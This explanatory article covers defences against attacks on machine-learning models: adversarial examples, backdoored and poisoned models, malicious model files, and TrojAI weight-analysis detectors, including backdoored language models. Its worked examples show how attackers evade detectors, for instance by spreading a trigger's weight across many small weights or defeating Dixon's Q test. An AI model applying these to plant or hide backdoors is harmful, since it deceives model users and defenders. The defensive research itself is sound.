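# Static, dynamic and output-based inspection of machine-learning models as a defence against attack

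## What is inspected, and what it means to know the adversary

A machine-learning model is a function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. An attacker can make a model fail in ways that an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal. Some attackers alter an input slightly so that a sound model gets it wrong. Others tamper with the model before its user receives it, so that it misbehaves only on a signal they chose. Inspection is the attempt to detect either kind of attack. A defender can examine the model's parameters (static inspection), observe the model while it runs (dynamic inspection), or compare its outputs with a reference, such as its outputs on previously collected attacks (output-based inspection). How well inspection works depends heavily on what the defender knows or assumes about the attack, and on what the attacker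 knows about the inspection.

### A small classifier and how to attack it

Take a classifier that sorts images of handwritten digits into 3s and 7s. Write it as $f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the input, a list of pixel values, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative:

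$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Suppose the image has 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, all close to mid-grey so that they can move either way, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. A picture of a 7 scores −2. An attacker who knows the weights shifts every pixel by 0.03, or 3% of its range, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift raises the score by 0.003, so all 1,000 raise it by 3, to +1, and the label flips to "3". Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.1, because the shifts would mostly cancel.

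Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If each of $n$ features moves by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction, and the average weight has size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of features, even though no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in images of 3s and 7s, a linear classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a big shift, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. A neural network has no single list of weights to follow, but an attacker can compute the gradient of its error, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error, and then move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that does. With this "fast gradient sign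 method", they got a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

In an evasion attack, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the attacker leaves the finished model alone and changes its input. The altered input is called an adversarial example, but definitions of that term differ. NIST requires the altered input to resemble the original. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know, require only that someone crafted the input to produce a wrong answer, and treat inputs derived from a harmless original as a special case. A detector that looks for small perturbations therefore covers only NIST's narrower definition.

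Poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker controls some of the training data, the training code or the model's parameters. Crude poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, and NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it. Subtler poisoning creates a backdoor, or trojan. The model then behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose in advance. NIST traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a target class. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch.

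The linear classifier can carry a backdoor too. If no genuine digit touches the pixel in the top corner, that pixel is 0 in every clean image, and its weight has no effect on any clean score. An attacker can therefore set the weight to 4 without changing the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Anyone who then sets that pixel to 1 adds 4 to the score, so the 7 that scored −2 now scores +2 and is classified as a 3.

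### What each kind of inspection needs

Static inspection needs the parameters. In the example, someone who lists the weights will see a 4 among a thousand values of size 0.1 and ask what it is doing there. The defender can do this once, before anyone uses the model, and does not need to have seen the trigger. On the other hand it cannot catch an evasion attempt, since evasion leaves the parameters exactly as they were. (It might reveal that a model is easy to evade, which is a different finding.)

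Dynamic inspection needs a running model and a way to record either its activations, which are the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its answer, or the queries users send. It can catch evasion attempts as they arrive, but it can catch a backdoor only once the trigger appears in an input, which may be too late.

Output-based inspection requires the least access to the model. A customer who pays to query a model on someone else's server sees only its outputs, not its parameters or activations. To inspect those outputs, the customer needs a reference to compare them with. If the reference consists of outputs on known adversarial examples, the detector incorporates knowledge of past attacks.

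Static and dynamic inspection overlap, because many checks on a stored model also run it. NIST describes one called Artificial Brain Simulation, which stimulates neurons in a suspect network, measures the resulting activations, and tries to reconstruct a trigger from them. The defender needs both the parameters and the running network, although no users are involved. NIST's own category of "model inspection" avoids the distinction by including any analysis of a trained model before deployment. A workable rule is to classify a check by the source of its inputs. It is static if the defender feeds its own probes to a stored model to judge the parameters, and dynamic if the inputs come from users.

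### Where the words come from

The terms "static" and "dynamic" come from software security. A static analysis tool looks for bugs in a program without executing it (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). It typically converts source code into a syntax tree, uses the tree to build a graph of possible execution paths, and searches the graph for violations of coding rules. Dynamic analysis executes a path through the program and looks for vulnerabilities there.

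The Microsoft team interviewed 28 organisations to find out how much of this existed for machine learning, speaking to both the developers who built the models and the people responsible for security. Toolkits for dynamic testing, which attack a model and record how it fails, already existed. Static analysis, they wrote, was "less explored", and the most they could cite was a tool that maps the calls within machine-learning code. Most organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper gives the figure as 25 of 28 in the introduction and 22 of 25 in the findings, which exclude three government bodies that had not answered satisfactorily. Only 5 of the 28 claimed working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One respondent called conventional software attacks a known unknown, and attacks on models an "unknown unknown". The sample leaned towards security-sensitive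 fields and left out startups, so the results probably overstate how prepared the industry was at the time.

The terms "static" and "dynamic" are borrowed from software analysis and fit machine learning imperfectly. A static tool for code can enforce rules because people wrote the language and know which constructs are dangerous. Model parameters have no such rules, so nobody can call a weight of 0.1 a violation.

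Model files contain parameters and, often, code. Developers commonly download trained models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, and some file formats run code as part of loading. The best known is Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A malicious file can therefore take over the computer of whoever opens it, without manipulating the model's predictions. Hubs scan for such files, mostly with static scanners. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, argue that scanners should also run the file and watch what it does to the host.

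### Signatures and pictures of normal behaviour

Their argument depends on an older distinction between signature detection and anomaly detection. A signature detector looks for matches to descriptions of known attacks, so it only catches attacks that have been seen before. An anomaly detector flags whatever departs from normal behaviour, so it requires knowing what is normal. If harmless cases vary widely, it will either raise many false alarms or have to tolerate so much variation that it also lets attacks through.

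Somebody has to know about an exploit before they can write a signature for it. In early 2025 researchers disclosed a way to run arbitrary code through the supposedly safe file format of Keras, a popular machine-learning framework, even with safe mode on. The exploit abused how Keras looks up and builds the parts of a model, which earlier exploits had not done. No scanner could have had a rule for it before the disclosure. Afterwards Hugging Face added detection rules from the security company Protect AI that named the flaw, but Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the hub still missed instances of it weeks later.

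Their own system, RE-MOAT, is an anomaly detector. It records system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or contact a network) and compares them with a list of what a given framework normally does in a given phase, such as loading a model or making predictions. To draw up the lists, the team ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 more from Hugging Face, and an analyst checked each new kind of action by hand. The lists were short, with between 4 and 21 entries each and 27 distinct entries in all. Unlike text editors, models loaded by the same framework hardly differ from one another in what they do to a computer.

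RE-MOAT flagged all 31 demonstration attacks in the team's tests, including ones that used a Keras weakness nobody had yet made public. In a sweep of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face it flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed every one as malicious. The sweep covered loading only, and the manual checks covered flagged files, so it says a lot about false alarms and rather little about attacks that got through. For those the better evidence is a comparison on 334 files that an earlier project had already labelled. The team scored each tool twice, once under its own labels and once under the earlier ones:

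| Tool | What it flags | Clean files wrongly flagged (own / earlier labels) | Malicious files missed (own / earlier labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Known suspicious constructs in the file | 12.7% / 6.3% | 8.5% / 8.8% |
| Fickling | Imports outside an allowlist | 42.5% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Anything beyond loading weights | 42.5% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% |
| PickleBall | Operations outside a policy derived from the library's code | 26.5% / 20.5% | 0% / 0% |
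| ModelTracer | A fixed set of suspicious calls, watched at run time | 0.4% / 0.4% | 28.8% / 47.5% |
| RE-MOAT | Host interactions outside an allowlist, watched at run time | 0% / 0% | 0% / 26.2% |

ModelTracer runs the model but still misses more than a quarter of the attacks, because it watches only for a short, predefined list of suspicious calls. Dynamic inspection therefore does not necessarily catch new attacks. Fickling and PyTorch's weights-only mode miss no attacks but reject around two in five clean files. The weights-only figure is a little unfair, because that mode was never meant to load files containing more than weights.

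The perfect score in the last row of the table depends on a change of labels. Under the earlier labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled those 21 as harmless because they do no damage to the host; 18 of them only print a message or do something similar. That view of what an attack is is defensible, but it is also the view built into their detector. They do not claim that RE-MOAT works against an attacker who knows about the monitoring and tries to evade it. They also exclude attacks on a model's predictions, as they must, because the digit classifier with a weight of 4 in the corner makes the same system calls as the clean one.

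There is no comparably short list of normal behaviour for detecting backdoors in a model's parameters. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. An anomaly detector for model weights therefore relies on a belief about attackers, even though it stores no attack signatures. This makes it adversary-aware in the same sense as a detector trained on known attacks, although its knowledge of the adversary is harder to see because it is contained in the detector's assumptions.

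### Who knows what about whom

The defender who checks the corner weight assumes that a backdoor consists of a few unusually large weights. An attacker who knows about the check can avoid using one pixel with a weight of 4 and instead give a weight of +0.1 to each of forty pixels along the edge that no genuine digit touches. A trigger that lights all forty still adds 4 to the score, but every weight in the model is now of ordinary size, so the defender finds nothing.

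In that case, the defender believed that backdoors make large weights, and the attacker knew that the defence measured the size of single weights. What each side knows about the other can vary independently. A defender may have thousands of samples of an attack whose author has never heard of the detector, which is how most detectors are first tested. Or the defender may know almost nothing about an attacker who has read the detector's source code. A good score in the first situation does not show that the detector will work in the second.

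It helps to grade the attacker's knowledge of the defence:

- With no knowledge, the attacker does not realise that a detector is present and attacks the model as if it stood alone.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows which detection method the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but does not have the detector's parameters or the exact data behind them.
- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the detector itself, parameters included, and can rehearse against it.

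An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Many detectors, including some that had previously looked excellent, have done badly against these attacks.

The more familiar terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe something slightly different. In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker knows everything about the machine-learning system, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box. But an attacker can know every parameter of a classifier without knowing that a detector is monitoring it, and papers that use only the term "white-box" may not make clear whether the attacker knows about the detector.

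Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and the defence. Within each category, they rank items by whether one can be computed from another. For example, someone with the model's parameters can compute its scores on any input, and someone with the scores can work out the label, but the label alone is not enough to recover the scores. Fenaux and Kerschbaum complain that researchers studying attacks and defences have long neglected to state what the attacker knows, which makes results hard to compare.

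The most obvious form of knowledge about an attack is a sample of past attacks, but it may also be the most misleading. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, point out that finding $n$ inputs that break a system shows only that at least $n$ such inputs exist. Security requires an upper bound on that number. A model that withstands the fast gradient sign method may still fail against a slower attack that searches more thoroughly.

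Real attackers may also use cruder methods than researchers do. In a study reported by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing web page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients. A detector tuned to the fine-grained noise of academic attacks would have been tuned to the wrong kind of change.

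### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a number for each input or model and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. If the two rates are equal, the detector is useless, because an alarm is equally likely with or without an attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define an indistinguishable attack as one that makes the two rates equal for a given detector.

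Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of them, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

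A high ROC-AUC can hide a detector that nobody would want to operate. The reason is the base rate, the share of cases that really are attacks. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 carries a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 5%. Run it on 100,000 models. Of the 100 with backdoors it catches 95. Of the 99,900 clean ones it flags 4,995. That makes 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are right, or about 1.9%. In general, with base rate $\pi$,

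$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For even half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. Catching the last 5% of backdoors would barely help: the share of correct alarms would go from 1.9% to 2.0%.

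Malicious files can be very rare in practice. In the Hugging Face sweep, Digregorio and colleagues confirmed 23, or about 3 in every 10,000 files. ModelTracer's false positive rate of 0.4% is low, but it comes from a single error on 275 clean files, too few for a reliable estimate. If that rate held across the whole sweep, ModelTracer would raise roughly 280 false alarms, and at most 23 correct ones on the files confirmed as malicious.

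## Weight statistics in the TrojAI programme

Checking weights one at a time misses a backdoor spread over forty small weights. Statistics for a whole layer may still reveal it, because forty extra positive weights slightly shift the layer's average and spread. But clean models also differ from one another, and nobody can say in advance how large a shift is suspicious. Defenders therefore usually collect many models, some clean and some with backdoors, and train a second model to tell them apart by their weights.

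The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested this approach at length in a programme called TrojAI. It announced the programme in February 2019 and started work the following year. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), came out in January 2026. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. After an extension in 2022, the research teams tried to remove backdoors as well as detect them.

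### Hidden test models

NIST and its partners ran the tests and built 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them with backdoors. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors. For each detection round, NIST and its partners divided the models into a training set, which they published with labels, and a test set, which they kept on their own servers. Most rounds also had a holdout set. Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on the hidden models with the network disconnected and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

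This arrangement prevented researchers from looking at a test model and adjusting the answer on a hunch. However, teams could submit about twice a day, so they could in principle have tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error. The holdout models were there to expose such tuning.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. The builders made the images by pasting traffic signs onto street scenes. The triggers in the early rounds were coloured polygons or photo filters that tinted the whole picture. Later rounds moved on to text classifiers, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models of up to 9 billion parameters. The triggers also became more selective, and some worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, the builders also put the trigger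 on images of other classes and left those labels correct.

At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability $p$ that it has a backdoor, and pays a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the model has a backdoor} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it is clean} \end{cases}$$

A detector that gives every model a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per model. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of containing a trojan produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 0.999 produces a loss of 6.9, although both answers lead to the same false alarm. Teams learned to clip extreme probabilities and spent a good deal of time on calibration. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

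### From weights to a score

A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley used the most direct method, which is to compute simple statistics of the weights in each layer of a model. These were the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, along with measures of how lopsided and heavy-tailed the distribution is. The team computed them either for the whole layer or separately for each channel, a slice of the layer that handles one kind of visual feature.

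The next statistics are norms, which measure the overall size of a layer's weights. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The team also arranged each layer's weights as a matrix and computed its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) stretches one direction by 3 and another by 4, so its singular values are 3 and 4, and its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$.

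The team joined these numbers into one long list for each model. They then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), on the lists from models labelled clean or backdoored. To inspect a new model, the defender computes its list and uses the classifier to estimate the probability that the model is backdoored. The defender does not run the model, so they need no input data and do not have to know what the model is for.

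In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored models have larger weight norms, as might be expected because they must react strongly to a small trigger. In image classifiers from TrojAI's round 11, the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so heavily that a threshold on them did no better than guessing. A random forest given the norm of each layer separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly, so the norms contain some information about backdoors, but Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification for why.

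Their own method, linear weight analysis, uses the weights themselves instead of summary statistics. It works like the linear digit classifier, with a model's weights in place of the pixels and a learned coefficient for each. Since a network may have hundreds of millions of weights, the method first picks the 25 layers whose parameters best separate clean from backdoored models in the training set. It then ranks each weight in those layers by how well its value alone separates the two groups, and keeps the top 1,000. The ranking uses the distance of a weight's ROC-AUC from 0.5, because the classifier can assign negative coefficients, which makes a weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.2 as useful as one with 0.8.

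Picking a thousand weights out of millions can easily produce false discoveries. Suppose a network has ten million weights, none of which carries any information, and the defender has 20 clean and 20 backdoored models to learn from. By chance alone, the thousand weights that best separate the two groups would each have a ROC-AUC of roughly 0.85 or higher, or 0.15 or lower. Only a test on fresh models can distinguish this from a real signal, which is one reason TrojAI's hidden test sets matter.

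### Neurons in a different order

Comparing weight number 4,117 across models makes sense only if it has the same role in each, and often it does not. For example, a hidden layer might have two neurons, one with incoming weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the other with 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. Swapping the two neurons along with their outgoing connections leaves the network's function unchanged, but the first weight in the list becomes 0.3 instead of 0.5. A layer of 100 neurons has more than $10^{157}$ such orderings, and training from random initial weights is equally likely to produce any of them.

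Statistics such as the mean and the norm do not depend on the order of the neurons, and neither do singular values. For raw weights, Huster and colleagues remove the dependence on order by flattening each layer into a list and sorting it. Both versions of the two-neuron layer become −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9. The first entry is always the smallest weight and the last is always the largest, so the classifier can compare weights of the same rank across models. However, sorting discards the information about what each weight connected.

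Whether sorting is worthwhile depends on how the models were initialised. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition separate from TrojAI, used models trained from random weights. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the ROC-AUC there from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on classifiers of traffic signs. Most TrojAI models for images and text, by contrast, started from a common pre-trained model. Their neurons stay in roughly the same positions as in that model, and sorting destroys this alignment. In one comparison on round 11, sorting cut the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one family of networks and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. In the same report, however, sorted weights also score 0.99 on round 11 as a whole, so it is unclear how much sorting harms detection there.

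An attacker can also shuffle neurons on purpose without weakening the backdoor. A team at SRI International therefore built detectors whose output cannot depend on the order of the neurons. These scored 0.98 on the first round of game-playing agents. On the round with PDF malware detectors, the best of them scored 0.80 from weights alone, while the Berkeley team's plain statistics scored 0.99.

### Scores by round

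The table shows the ROC-AUC of the two main methods. The last column gives the best result among the other detectors that Reese and colleagues compare with linear weight analysis.

| Round | Task of the inspected models | Layer statistics | Linear weight analysis | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
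| 12 | Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are very good, and most of them were cheap. Computing and classifying the statistics for every model in round 12 took about ten minutes. (Round 13 took 34 hours, because the team extracted many more features there.)

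In round 13, unlike the other rounds, linear weight analysis did hardly better than guessing, although it had scored 0.96 on object detectors three rounds earlier. The number of training models does not explain this, since round 13 offered 121 and round 15, where the method scored 0.97, offered 120. The SRI team also failed on round 13 with a related method, which analysed the gradients of the weights, and suggested that the round's triggers might have been too diverse to leave a consistent mark. Triggers in object detection can change an object's label, delete or move its bounding box, or add a box where there is nothing. If each kind of attack alters the weights differently, a classifier with about forty examples per architecture may have too few of each to learn from. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Another detector scored 0.93 on the round, so there was a signal to find.

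In the third malware round, the layer statistics had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, so they ranked backdoored models above clean ones more often than not. But their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Their cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 that a detector gets by answering 0.5 every time, so a defender who took those probabilities at face value would have been better off with no detector.

### An outlier in the last layer

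Labelled models are expensive, and most people who download a model have none. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) looked for a check that doesn't need them. They examined only the last layer of a classifier, whose weight matrix has one row per class. The rest of the network turns an image into a list of features $z$, and the score of class $i$ is row $W_i$ multiplied by $z$.

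Their argument follows from how training changes the rows. After each image, the usual algorithm updates every row:

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the image's label is $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the network gave to class $i$. The bracket is positive only when the image's label is $i$. In most common networks the features cannot be negative, because the preceding layer sets negative values to zero. So each image raises the weights in the row for its own class and lowers those in all the other rows.

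A backdoor disturbs this pattern. The attacker puts the trigger on images of every class and labels them with the target class $t$. Row $W_t$ therefore gains weight from the features of every class, and its average weight should be higher than that of the other rows.

To decide whether it does, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. Sort the row averages, take the gap between the largest and the second largest, and divide by the full range:

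$$Q = \frac{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{second}}}{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{smallest}}}$$

Row sums give the same $Q$ as row averages, because all rows have the same length. Here is an invented example with ten classes, whose row sums are

−1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.3.

The gap between the two largest row sums is 3.3 − 0.8 = 2.5 and the range is 3.3 + 1.2 = 4.5, so $Q$ is 0.56. If the last row had summed to 1.1 instead, $Q$ would be 0.3/2.3, or 0.13. With a threshold of 0.38, which Fields and colleagues used for polygon triggers, the test flags the first model but not the second. It also identifies the target class as the one whose row has the largest sum.

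On TrojAI image classifiers with polygon triggers, that threshold missed 2% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Models with photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. Fields and colleagues write that they missed only 2% of these models at a false positive rate of 9%, but their table lists 16.3% missed at that rate. The table is probably right, since it also shows that cutting the misses to 4.7% would mean flagging 44.6% of clean models.

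A defender can set the threshold without reference models by using the published critical values for Dixon's test, such as 0.468 for eight classes at 90% confidence. But the natural spread of the rows differs between architectures and datasets, and Reese and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on a large collection of networks labelled as clean or backdoored.

The test also relies on assumptions about the attacker, including that the trigger works on images of every class and that there is only one target class. If the trigger turns only stop signs into speed limits, the target row gains from one extra class instead of all of them, and by the same argument it should stand out much less. If the invented model has a second backdoor, and the row that summed to 0.8 now sums to 3.1, $Q$ falls to 0.2/4.5, or 0.04, and the test no longer flags the model. TrojAI's builders put up to four triggers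 in some of their models, each with its own source and target class.

An attacker who knows the test has an easier way to evade it. Suppose one feature is zero for every input, as happens when a neuron never activates. The attacker sets the target row's weight on that feature to −2.4. The row now sums to 0.9 and $Q$ drops to 0.05, but the model's answers stay the same, including its answers to the trigger. The defender could ignore features that are always zero, but would need some data to identify them.

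### Larger models

The Berkeley team varied the size of the model while keeping the dataset and type of trigger fixed, and found that weight analysis detected backdoors less well in larger models. They reason that a backdoor requires large changes to some weights in a small network, but can be spread over many tiny changes in a large one. The forty edge pixels of the digit classifier worked on the same principle. By this logic, a backdoor should be hardest to detect in a large network that performs an easy task, because the network has spare capacity.

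The team is rightly cautious about the result. A larger model yields more features, and a detector with more features needs more example models to avoid learning chance patterns. Part of the decline may therefore come from a shortage of examples, which a defender could in principle fix. Architecture may also contribute, because size tends to vary with architecture and backdoors show more clearly in some architectures than in others.

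The scores by round do not follow model size either. The question-answering models of round 15 average about 570 megabytes and the object detectors of round 13 about 295, based on the total storage that Reese and colleagues list for each dataset. The layer statistics scored 0.95 on the question-answering models and 0.75 on the smaller object detectors. The two rounds differ in almost everything else, so this does not contradict the team's finding, but it suggests that the kind of attack and the kind of task can matter more than a twofold difference in size.

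### What the labelled models tell the detector

A weight classifier contains no description of any trigger, which papers on the subject often present as an advantage. Instead, it is trained on labelled models. To produce them, someone has to choose an architecture, a dataset, a way of inserting backdoors and a set of triggers, and then train dozens or hundreds of networks. Huster and colleagues describe the training models as samples from a "model generation process". The hidden test models in a TrojAI round came from the same process, but in practice an attacker uses their own.

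*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar point about an older technique, which subtracts a known clean model's weights from a suspect model's and compares the difference with a library of signatures. Like other signature detectors, it misses any trojan whose signature is not in the library, and ordinary users have no good way to build a library. A trained classifier is more flexible because it can generalise from its training examples, though experiments are needed to show how far.

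Linear weight analysis can also use a clean original. When all the models in a round descend from the same pre-trained network, it first subtracts that network's weights, leaving only the changes made by further training. Without this step, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. It therefore helps the defender to know which public model the attacker started with. This is often easy to find out, but a dishonest supplier could misstate it.

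NIST's evaluators tested generalisation by running the detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 (image classification, August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. The detectors were the teams' full entries, so the results are not specific to weight analysis. The best round 2 detectors did well on round 2 models, but only a little of that performance carried over to round 3, and little or none to round 4. One team's strongest round 3 entries failed on both other rounds. Another team had entries that did well on rounds 2 and 3, but none of them did well on round 4.

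By round 4 that second team had entries that did well on rounds 4 and 2 and tolerably on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme because the detectors were becoming more general. But the training models from rounds 2 and 3 had been public for months by then, so the team could have learned from them. Performance on a later round is a better guide to how a detector would handle a new attack, and no entry from round 3 did well on round 4. However, the evaluators scored these tests in cross-entropy, and a detector that still ranks unfamiliar models correctly can score badly on that measure if its probabilities are off, so the real drop in performance may be smaller than it looks.

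Overfitting within a round was easier to detect and correct. One team's early entries in round 4 were nearly perfect on the training models but poor on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed NIST's threshold for beating the round. In the cases they examined, the evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

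The developers of linear weight analysis got a more hopeful result on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They trained 400 models from random weights, using two architectures and two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. With sorted weights, 20 training models were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95. When they trained the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other, it still reached up to 0.99, so it had learned something about backdoors that was not specific to the trigger pattern.

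This is evidence that a weight classifier can detect a trigger that was not in its training data. However, only the trigger's appearance was new. The same people had trained all the models on the same pictures, and both triggers were visual patterns. The test therefore represents a defender who knows nearly everything about how the attacker works except what the trigger looks like. Detectors did much worse between rounds of TrojAI, when several of these conditions changed at once.

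Neither experiment involved an attacker who was trying to evade the detector. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could deliberately alter the weights to avoid detection, and propose training detectors against such attempts. Linear weight analysis looks especially vulnerable because it is open to the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images, in which many small changes add up. Here the inputs are a thousand weights, and the attacker controls all of them. The attacker would still have to check that the backdoor and the model's ordinary accuracy survive the changes, but that may not be difficult in a network with millions of other weights.

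### Language models and the programme's conclusions

TrojAI did not hold a round on language models until April 2024. That round offered 12 models for training and 12 for testing, compared with 1,000 training models in the first image round. Nobody is likely to train hundreds of large language models, half of them with backdoors, so that a classifier can learn from their weights. Methods that need a large labelled collection of models are therefore weakest on large language models, which people now care about most.

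Even so, the best entries from four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in that round. The backdoors were unusually obvious. To qualify for the round, a model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time, and some models had learned the trigger phrase well enough to complete it from its first word. The evaluators then tried the four detectors on 12 models that had failed to qualify because their triggers worked less often. The scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

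This matters because an attacker does not always need a reliable trigger. One that works 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Assuming that a backdoor works nearly every time did a great deal of harm in the language models but little in the question-answering round, where the same kind of test produced a median loss of less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC.

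Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for them. They point to the enormous number of possible text inputs and to triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. These mainly hinder methods that search for the trigger, whereas weight analysis is limited by the size of the models and the lack of labelled examples. The verdict is also stronger than their experiments support. They tested few models, none above 9 billion parameters, and call the experiments introductory. But nothing in the programme's results suggests that weight statistics would work on a much larger model from an unknown source.

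They judge weight analysis fast and effective on smaller models, if reference models are available. They rate trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model, as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computing time, but it can produce a candidate trigger as evidence, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability.

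False alarms were a problem for the teams throughout the programme. A clean model can look backdoored if it is inaccurate or has an accidental weakness that behaves like a trigger. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, presumably because their mistakes differed.

The evaluators also examined which properties of a model affected the detectors' performance. Changing the architecture or source dataset reduced performance relatively little. The detectors were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy, the amount of noise and the characteristics of the trigger. An attacker who trains the model chooses most of these, and can change the learning rate without knowing anything about the detector.

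## Reconstructing hidden triggers: Neural Cleanse and Microsoft's 2026 scanner

Unlike a weight classifier, trigger inversion does not need labelled models that resemble the suspect one. It is the method that TrojAI's evaluators rated highest. The defender runs the suspect model on their own inputs and searches for a pattern that acts as a trigger. This still counts as static inspection because the inputs come from the defender, not from users.

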